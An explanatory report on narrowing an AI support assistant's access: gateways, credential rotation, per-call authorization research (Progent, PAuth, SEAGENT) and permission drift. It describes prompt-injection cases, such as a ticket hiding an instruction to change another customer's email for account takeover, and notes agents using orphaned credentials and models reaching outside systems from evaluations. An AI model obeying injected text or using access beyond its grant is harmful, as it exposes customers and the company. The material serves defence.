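For a database, the simplest option is a view, a saved query that looks like a table. The assistant needs invoice dates, amounts and payment status but not bank details, so an administrator could create a view without them:

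```
CREATE VIEW support_invoices AS
  SELECT customer_id, invoice_date, amount, status
  FROM invoices;

GRANT SELECT ON support_invoices TO support_assistant;
```

These commands only add access. The assistant's login still belongs to the "finance jobs" group, which can read and change the whole invoice table, so the administrator also has to remove the login from that group. This is a reasonable step because the database log, which now covers a month-end, shows no changes under "support_assistant", and the head of billing knows of no reason for any.

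The view still lets the assistant list every customer's invoices in one query. A stored procedure, a small program inside the database, can prevent that, for example by taking one customer number and one month and returning only the matching invoices. The administrator then lets the assistant's login run the procedure but not read the view or the table. The procedure has to treat its inputs strictly as values, because building a query by joining pieces of text brings back the risk of SQL injection.

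An assistant that calls the procedure once for every customer can still copy all the invoices. A gateway could limit each task to, say, three customers, which would allow for a family with several accounts.

A read-only copy of the database is a good choice if the assistant needs to run many different queries. The assistant can't damage the original, and a slow query won't delay the billing job. But the copy exposes the same information as the original unless someone removes fields from it, so it doesn't by itself protect against theft. The copy can also be out of date, and a customer who paid this morning may hear that her invoice is still unpaid, so the assistant should say how old its information is.

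The ticketing system has no database that the company can reach, only a static key with full access. A gateway therefore has to check both the operation and its arguments. The records that the assistant's software has collected show that it reads tickets, replies to them, and closes them when customers confirm that the problem is solved. The rules might be:

```
ALLOW    read ticket       if it is in the support queue
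ALLOW    reply to ticket   if it is the ticket for this task
ALLOW    close ticket      if it is the ticket for this task
REFUSE   everything else
```

The assistant's software identifies the task's ticket to the gateway, and the model cannot change it. Without the last rule, the assistant would automatically gain access to any new operations a vendor added.

The gateway also has to interpret a request exactly as the ticketing system does. If a request contains two ticket numbers, the gateway might check one while the ticketing system acts on the other. Writing a new request from the checked values is safer than forwarding the original. The gateway still can't check whether a reply is truthful or harmless, so a misled assistant could send a customer bad advice without breaking these rules.

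### Closing the old route

While the old and new credentials both work, the company is exposed to everything that either one permits. If a thief has the old CRM token with 59 permissions, issuing a new one with 13 does not limit what the thief can do. The new token may not restrain the assistant either. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find an orphaned credential and use it to gain more access.

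An engineer has a copy of the ticketing key on a laptop, and nobody knows where else it is. If the company installs the gateway and leaves the key unchanged, anyone with a copy can bypass the new rules, so the company has to replace the key. If the vendor allows only one key at a time, the old and new keys can't run in parallel, and creating a new one will instantly cut off every program that uses the old one.

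The gateway can make the change safer. At first it uses the old key, while engineers move each known program to the gateway and give it its own credential. They also check host and network records for company machines that still contact the ticketing system directly. Then, on a quiet morning, the administrator replaces the old key with a new one stored only in the gateway. Programs that go through the gateway keep working. Any that the engineers missed will fail, and the engineers can move them as their owners get in touch. The engineers can't go back to the old key, but they can loosen a gateway rule within minutes if the assistant needs more access.

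The company should also block the assistant's server from contacting the ticketing system except through the gateway. If the vendor can restrict the key to certain internet addresses, the administrator should allow only the gateway's, so that a stolen copy would not work from anywhere else.

The assistant's old configuration contained the database password for "fin_batch", and copies may survive in backups. Engineers can create a new login with the same permissions for the billing job, move the nightly run and the staff's afternoon reruns to it, and then disable "fin_batch". This is the same sequence as for the CRM token, even though the billing job isn't an AI system.

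| Connection | Old credential | New credential | What closes the old route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticketing system | Static key with full access, in unknown hands | The assistant's own gateway credential, with the four rules above; only the gateway holds the new key | The administrator replaces the old key, and a test call with it fails |
| CRM | Token with 60 permissions at launch | Token with 13 permissions, two of which work only in January | The administrator revokes the old token, and every route rejects it |
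| Invoice database | "fin_batch", shared with the billing job | "support_assistant", which can only run the invoice lookup | The administrator removes the new login from "finance jobs" and disables "fin_batch" |
| Company email | OAuth grant over all mailboxes | New grant to read and send from the support mailbox | The administrator revokes the old grant, and its refresh token stops working |

The company should move one connection at a time, so that engineers know which change to roll back if a ticket fails.

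### Anthropic's hardening programme

Anthropic has described a much larger retrofit. In early April 2026, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over research and other work where necessary. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff used autonomous agents on a scale that its existing access controls and monitoring weren't built for.

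The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. It also retired shared internal services and old infrastructure configurations, and expanded monitoring of its servers.

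Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers and some researchers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before going back to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Exit criteria are a sensible way to keep people from returning to feature development while the old credentials are still valid, which is a common problem with retrofits.

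The account is self-reported and gives no counts from before and after, so readers can't tell how far the number of accounts with standing access fell. Anthropic doesn't publish the exit criteria or say which services broke. It reports flagging more than 10% of the environments in one review, but those were faulty training exercises for its models, unrelated to excess access. The programme is still good evidence that a large AI company can give this work priority over new products for several months.

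Anthropic says the programme also overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran, and its models reached real organisations' systems from evaluation environments. It maintains that its internal security played no part in those incidents, because a partner's environment had internet access by mistake. That explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that a thorough retrofit needs to include connections on other companies' machines.

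### NIST's plans for a practical guide

In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues seek views on a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. They ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. They also ask how to issue, update and revoke its keys, and whether its access rules can change when it gains a new tool.

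The project would test existing standards rather than invent new ones. Besides OAuth and MCP, the candidates include SPIFFE, which gives a running program an identity it can prove cryptographically, and SCIM, which could create and remove an agent's accounts across several systems. At first the work would cover only agents inside organisations, not those from untrusted outside sources. The support assistant would qualify, even though many of the people who write to it are strangers.

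Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles for the project. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), under these principles, each agent should have its own accountable identity, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST accepts that current technology and standards don't fully meet all ten.

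In mid-November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as open for comments ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI). The centre had released a summary of the responses and set no deadline for further comments. It plans demonstrations, then a practice guide with worked examples and build details. The guide should help companies choose among the mechanisms, but the concept paper doesn't discuss how to move a running service from an old credential to a new one.

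## Does narrowed access still fit when the agent's tasks, tools or model change?

After the retrofit, the support assistant has 13 CRM permissions, three kinds of action on tickets, one invoice lookup, and the right to read and send mail in the support mailbox. Suppose the company adds a tool for issuing refunds, bringing the total to 20 permissions. Each one is justified, but no single ticket needs all 20. A fixed set of permissions has to cover every task the assistant may receive, so it is too broad for almost any one of them.

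| | Refund for a double charge | Question about a forgotten password |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant needs to do | Read and answer the ticket, read the customer's record, look up her invoices, issue one refund | Read and answer the ticket |
| Permissions needed | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| What a misled assistant could also do | Refund the wrong amount or the wrong customer | Change the email address on someone's account |

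The last risk is serious because a stranger could ask about a forgotten password and add an instruction to change the email address on another customer's account. The assistant can do this because honest customers ask it to correct their contact details. The stranger could then request a password reset, receive the link and take over the account. The company can't remove the permission without also ending address corrections.

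### Deciding access for each task or call

The alternative is to work out what each task needs when it arrives and allow only that. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that OAuth scopes can't do this because they cover a type of action, such as "transfer money", rather than a particular one, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". Finer scopes don't solve the problem because there are too many combinations of amount and recipient, and some values are unknown until the task is under way. For example, the right refund for a double charge depends on an invoice the assistant hasn't read yet.

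The "authorization_details" field described earlier can hold exact values, but Sharma and colleagues object that every call would then need its own approval. Researchers have built several systems meant to avoid these per-call approvals.

MiniScope chooses among the OAuth scopes that a service already offers. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that MiniScope orders these scopes by which ones contain others, then chooses between the remaining options with an integer program, a method for finding the combination with the lowest total weight that meets set conditions. That combination isn't always clearly the least powerful. If one scope covers every detail of a single customer and another covers the names of all customers, neither contains the other, so the choice depends on the weight someone gave each scope. MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether there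 is only one best answer.

AgenTRIM limits tools instead of scopes. It uses an agent's code and activity records to establish which tools the agent has, then filters the available tools at each step.

Progent also checks the values in each call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, whose third version dates from May 2026, have a language model write rules from the user's request before the agent starts work. For the double charge, the rules might be:

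```
ALLOW   read ticket        when ticket = 51877
ALLOW   reply to ticket    when ticket = 51877
ALLOW   read customer      when customer = 88213
ALLOW   look up invoices   when customer = 88213
ALLOW   issue refund       when customer = 88213 and amount <= 60
```

Ordinary software checks each call against the rules and blocks anything they don't allow. As the agent learns more, the model may propose new rules. If the invoices show a duplicate charge of £42.50, the model could propose replacing the £60 limit with that exact amount. If a hidden instruction has misled the model, it might instead propose a rule that allows it to change an email address.

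Progent distinguishes the two proposals by comparing the calls they allow. Let *A*(*P*) be all the calls that the current rules *P* allow, and *P*′ the proposed rules. The change is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that the new rules allow nothing the old ones didn't. A logic program called an SMT solver checks this by searching for a call that only the new rules would allow. Progent applies a narrowing automatically. Any other change needs approval, from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

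Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, a system that moves the check to the services that receive the calls. In their main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the request, and each bank gets a copy. A model at Chase translates the request into simple code. Ordinary software then uses that code to derive the transfer Chase should expect, which is a payment to Citi of the balance divided by four.

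Citi reports a balance of $1,200 in a signed record that also states where the number came from. The agent passes this record to Chase, which checks the signature and the $1,000 condition, calculates $300, and accepts a payment of exactly that amount. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user. The agent can't forge the balance because it doesn't have Citi's signing key.

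### How the systems performed in tests

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second test, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents still completed their ordinary tasks about as well as before.

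The tests used GPT-4o for both the agent and the rules, and that model is now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. Progent also automatically approved every request for wider access, as a careless user might, which made the test harder. The rules written at the start accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks, and on their own they lowered AgentDojo's attack success rate to 2.5%.

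A 1% success rate is low for one attempt, but anyone can send a support desk as many tickets as they like. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 tickets would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The company therefore still needs to limit the harm one successful attack can do.

Sharma and colleagues built their own test by adding shopping tasks to AgentDojo. PAuth accepted every call needed for 100 ordinary tasks and stopped all 634 calls that the researchers had altered, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. When a call was stopped, the service asked the user whether to allow it, so someone who clicked "allow" without reading could still let a bad call through. PAuth asked no unnecessary questions in the 100 ordinary tasks, but by the rule of three, it could still do so in up to 3% of similar tasks. The tasks were also clearly worded,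 which real requests often aren't.

Language models probably cause most of the delay that PAuth and Progent add. PAuth uses a model at each service when a task begins, then ordinary software for later checks. Progent uses a model to write the first rules and, after tool calls, to judge whether they should change. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, described earlier, checks without a model took microseconds.

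### When the request comes from a stranger

A common objection is that requests are often ambiguous. A customer who writes "my bill looks wrong, please sort it out" might want an explanation, a refund or a new payment plan. Sharma and colleagues reply that this is a separate problem, because OAuth grants too much access even when the request is clear. They suggest that the agent restate the task and let the user confirm it.

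PAuth also asks the user when a value depends on text that a model has to interpret. If the task is to email "the third address in my contacts file", the service can't calculate the address, so no address will match. The agent can avoid the question by looking up the address first and highlighting it in the task text for the user to confirm.

These replies work well for someone instructing their own assistant but less well for a support desk, because both systems trust the person making the request. Progent assumes that the user's request is harmless and that attacks arrive later, in the data the agent reads. PAuth assumes that the user reviews every task carefully. A stranger who asks a support desk for a £500 refund can make the request clearly and confirm it without being entitled to the money.

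The company therefore has to decide what a ticket can authorise. For example, a refund rule could let a ticket start the process but require the invoice database to show a duplicate charge. The rule would then take the customer and the amount from the database, not the ticket.

### Rules written by a model

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write its rules by hand, and because hostile text in a tool's result could lead the model to loosen those rules. The second criticism seems to concern an earlier version. In the current version, hostile text may still influence the changes the model proposes, but the solver will detect any that widen access and request approval.

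That protection doesn't cover the first set of rules. If the model's first rules are too broad, the solver has nothing narrower to compare them with. Progent can require a person to review the first set, but at 55 tickets a day this would add a lot of work.

PAuth handles some of the model's mistakes by refusing by default. If the model can't produce valid code after two retries, the service authorises no calls for that task and asks the user. Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to cause extra questions for the user, not wrongly accepted calls. Four models made neither kind of error on the AgentDojo cases, though Sharma and colleagues accept that harder tasks may produce some.

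Another option is to keep the model from writing permissions. For the experiments in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers listed the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the service checked every request against the list. This is safer, but somebody has to write the lists. Shah and Kathrotia describe a middle course: a model extracts facts from a request, and fixed rules determine the decision. The support assistant's software could have a model label each ticket "refund", "password" or "address change", then apply the company's written rules for that label. The model could choose the wrong label, but it couldn't create a new permission.

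Staff may be less prone to approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "allow" without reading, than if they had to approve every call. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of rule changes needed approval. At that rate, even if each of the assistant's 440 daily calls led to a proposed change, staff would make about 26 decisions a day. A support team can manage that, although the rate on real tickets may be quite different. PAuth is designed to avoid approvals for intermediate steps, which matters because 44 of its 100 test tasks needed at least three tool calls.

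### Software that doesn't check arguments

Per-call limits help only if some part of the system checks the values in each call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents. The frameworks let developers control which tools an agent can use, but by default they did not authorise each call. A developer could hide the refund tool from an agent, but once the tool was available, the framework wouldn't check whether a £5,000 refund was appropriate.

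Hiding tools is still useful. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes showing an agent a risky tool only when the task needs it and a trusted check has succeeded. In the password example, the tool for changing an email address would stay hidden until the customer had confirmed the change through the old address. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the method doesn't catch bad arguments to a tool the agent may already use. It also fails if an attacker can fake the trusted check, for example if the software accepts a ticket containing the words "I have confirmed my address" as proof.

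PAuth can't enforce anything on an older system unless someone adds its software to that system or to the MCP server in front of it. PAuth also shows the text of the user's task to each service involved, which some companies may not accept. Progent is easier to retrofit because it can run as a proxy between the agent and its tools, much as the invented company's ticketing gateway already does.

### The case for fixed limits

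A fixed rule is much easier to verify. An engineer can test the gateway's ticketing rules once and expect the same results on every ticket. If a model writes new rules each time, the engineer can test only a sample of them. If something goes wrong, the investigator also has to find out which rules applied at the time.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, point out that the smallest set of actions a request needs may not be known in advance. Their system, SEAGENT, instead gives each agent, tool and database fixed labels and tracks how information passes between them. A rule might require the assistant to get a person's approval before changing an account's email address if it has read a stranger's message. This would have stopped the password attack, but staff would also have to approve every honest address correction.

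On its developers' benchmarks, SEAGENT stopped every attack, and agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it, at a similar speed. These results are at least as good as Progent's, but the tests differ, so they don't show which approach is better. SEAGENT depends on the tools coming from a trusted source and being labelled correctly.

Task-specific access also brings ongoing work and risk. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that narrow tokens need extra infrastructure and can complicate a workflow, and that a mistake in a detailed policy can break a function or create a new weakness. A small company may do better with ten simple rules its staff understand than with a system none of them can maintain.

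The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners offer a simpler way to make fixed limits fit by giving agents less to do. They suggest keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, considering other solutions for repetitive work, and using separate agents for different functions. The invented company could handle password questions with an ordinary reset page instead of an agent. It could also use one agent to answer general questions without access to the CRM, and another to prepare refunds for staff to approve. When an agent has fewer kinds of task, a fixed set of permissions can match the needs of each task more closely.

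### Task limits inside a fixed ceiling

The two approaches work best together, with fixed limits setting the maximum access and narrower limits set for each task. Sharma and colleagues explain that a company needs both because a $500 spending cap limits the damage from any payment but doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked for $100.

| Limit | Refund for a double charge | Question about a forgotten password |
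|---|---|---|
| Credential | All 20 permissions | All 20 permissions |
| Fixed rules for every ticket | No refund above £100, and only to the card that paid | No change of email address without confirmation through the old one |
| Rules for this task | One refund of £42.50 to customer 88213 | Read and answer this ticket only |

If the task rules are wrong, the fixed rules still apply. The credential's limits matter most if an attacker gets past both sets of rules, so the company shouldn't restore broad tokens just because it has added a per-call check.

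Progent supports both fixed rules and task rules, and the fixed rules take precedence. If a fixed rule forbids or explicitly allows a call, the task rules can't change the result. They decide only the calls that the fixed rules don't mention. A fixed "allow" for reading customer records would therefore let the assistant read any customer's record on any ticket. An engineer who wants to limit what the task rules can allow should write the fixed rules as a list of forbidden calls.

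How early the software sets the task limits also matters. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that predicts what access a task will need and limits the whole task to that access. It sets this limit before the agent reads any project files or tool output, so hostile text in them can't affect the limit. Other agents that help with the task can receive only part of that authority.

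A company doesn't need per-call checks on everything. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing the fixed permissions of all an organisation's agents together, to find combinations that need closer control. The support assistant clearly needs a check on every call that issues a refund or changes an email address, but not on calls that look up a shop's opening hours.

### Why checking each call doesn't prevent drift

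Access can become too broad even if software checks every call correctly. *CreepScope* (2026) states that "pointwise authorization and lifecycle least privilege are different properties." For example, the company might let the assistant issue vouchers during a three-month promotion. Every voucher may be legitimate, but if the permission remains after the promotion ends, the assistant has access it no longer needs.

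New tools are a common reason for access to grow. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of them could take actions instead of only reading data. MCP recommends that an agent start with minimal scopes and request more when it needs them, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*. This is a sensible start, but each new task can leave the agent with more access than before unless someone also removes old scopes.

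Limits that exist only as written instructions are especially likely to be lost. Shah and Kathrotia report that in one study, 84–96% of the security rules in instruction files had no matching control in the software. They also cite a test of programs that shorten an agent's working text when it gets too long. On average, these programs kept only 17% of the user's constraints. If "never refund more than £100" appears only in the assistant's instructions, the assistant could stop following it after a change of model or during a long conversation.

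### A year of changes in one Azure tenant

Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, examined how permissions changed in one large Azure tenant, an organisation's separate area of Microsoft's cloud. About 11,000 machine identities had permissions there at the start, and about 20,000 more appeared over roughly a year. These were accounts for software in general, not specifically for AI agents.

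Parisel took about 100 snapshots of the roles each identity held. He grouped identities with the same roles at the same level, such as a whole subscription or one group of resources, and traced how they moved between sets of permissions. He then looked for loops. For example, an identity might go from Reader to Owner, which allows almost everything, then to Contributor and back to Reader. Someone reviewing it while it was a Reader would rate it low risk. Parisel argues that reviewers should instead rate it by the most powerful role in the loop.

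He calls a loop a "ratchet" if at least one step has no direct reverse. In the example, the identity can go straight from Reader to Owner but has to pass through Contributor on the way back.

Most of the tenant was stable. Parisel sorted permission sets into families whose members had merged at some point, and 88.7% of the families contained only one set. In the largest changing family, 132 of about 1,200 identities (11%) repeatedly showed ratchets. In a family of about 20 identities, five did, and in another of the same size, none did.

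Parisel also tested whether a short observation period could predict which identities would show ratchets over the longer record. In the largest family, predictions from 15 snapshots included six false alarms. Predictions from 18 or 21 snapshots included none, but even those from 21 missed about one in five of the identities that showed ratchets in the full record.

These results are weaker evidence of rising privilege than the name "ratchet" suggests, because a one-way step doesn't have to lead to a more powerful role. The five identities in the small family shared a pattern that Parisel codes as 1/30, which represents one-way steps between permission sets with equal risk scores, so by his measure those five never gained privilege.

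He also says the strongest patterns recurred in 18 of 21 "independent" observation windows. But all the windows end on the same date, so each longer one contains the shorter ones, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. The prediction test used data from the same year as the outcomes it was predicting, and Parisel accepts that it probably overstates how well the method would work on new data. He didn't check whether any ratchet had led to a security incident, and the one tenant he studied may not be typical.

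The study does give a good reason to compare permissions over time instead of relying on a single review. Its figures on new accounts may be even more useful. Of about 12,000 later identities that Parisel could follow for long enough, 99.2% came to have the same permission set as an identity from the starting population, and nearly all of these had it in the first snapshot where they appeared. People or software probably create new accounts from existing templates. If so, correcting one overly broad template could prevent the same excess in hundreds of future accounts.

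### Comparing live access with the register

The inventory from the start of the retrofit can become a register of approved access. Software can then compare it, perhaps every night, with the permissions that each system reports. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend logging changes to identities and privileges, and auditing them regularly for drift.

| What the comparison finds | Likely explanation | Response |
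|---|---|---|
| A live permission that isn't in the register | Someone widened access during an outage | Remove it unless the owner can justify it that day |
| A registered permission that isn't live | It expired, or someone removed it | Check that no task has failed, then correct the register |
| An agent with no entry | A trial, or a program the first search missed | Block it if it can reach sensitive data; otherwise find its owner |
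| The same permissions but more data | Someone added data to a folder or account the agent can already reach | Review the new data as if it were a new connection |

Finding the last kind of change requires comparing effective access. Parisel's method records the level at which an identity has a role but not the particular resources, so it would miss some of these changes. For example, it could miss a move from one subscription to another.

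Reconciliation finds access that nobody approved, but not approved access that is no longer needed. If the voucher permission stays in both the register and the live system after the promotion ends, the two will still match.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes someone justify a permission again. The company could set the refund permission to expire after 90 days and lower-risk ones after a year. Before a permission expired, its owner would repeat the retrofit's review using fresh logs. If the owner did nothing, the permission would end.

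Expiry can also cause an outage if the owner is on holiday. The company should warn the owner and a deputy a month ahead, then disable the permission for a few weeks before deleting it, as it did with the old CRM token. Permissions for rare tasks need their own expiry dates, like the January ones for annual statements, so that they don't end just because nobody used them in the last 90 days.

The Directorate and its partners also want to prevent agents from changing their own privileges. They want any delegation of authority between agents to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Otherwise, a second agent might keep the refund tool's access after the tool's own access expired.

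### Events that should trigger a review

Some changes shouldn't wait for an expiry date:

| Event | Why the old permissions may no longer fit | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, or a new version of one | It may use existing permissions in a new way, or combine badly with another tool | What the tool can do with the credential, and whether an older tool is now unnecessary |
| New model | It may choose different tools for the same task | Permissions used and tasks completed on the same test tickets |
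| New owner | The reason for a permission may leave with the previous owner | Whether the new owner can explain each permission |
| New data source | It may contain sensitive data or text from strangers | What the assistant can read, and where it can send it |
| New kind of task | The fixed set may have to grow | Whether a separate agent would be safer |

The Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents when their tools, models or access to resources change. The company should add a change of owner to its list, because many of the retrofit's difficulties began when nobody could explain an access grant from 2024.

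When the model changes, engineers should test which tools the new one uses as well as whether its answers are good. In the experiments described earlier, models differed greatly in how often they used a powerful tool when an ordinary one would do. Logs from the old model are therefore weak evidence of what access the new one will need. Engineers can run both models on the same few hundred past tickets in a test copy of the systems, then compare the calls they make and the refusals they receive. If the new model needs a broader permission for a task the old one completed without it, the engineers should first try correcting the tool's description or its error message.

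New data can widen access without anyone changing a permission. Suppose the company starts storing scanned identity documents in its customer records. The assistant's permission to read a record, which once exposed only an address and a phone number, now exposes those documents too. The person who adds them may not know that the assistant exists, so the company should check what the assistant can read as part of approving new data, not only when it changes the assistant.

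Some changes in the assistant's behaviour should lead to restricted access before any review. The Directorate and its partners recommend automatically restricting an agent when it behaves unexpectedly. If the assistant normally issues five refunds a day and then issues 40 in an hour, the gateway should suspend its refund permission, and staff can issue refunds by hand until someone finds the cause.
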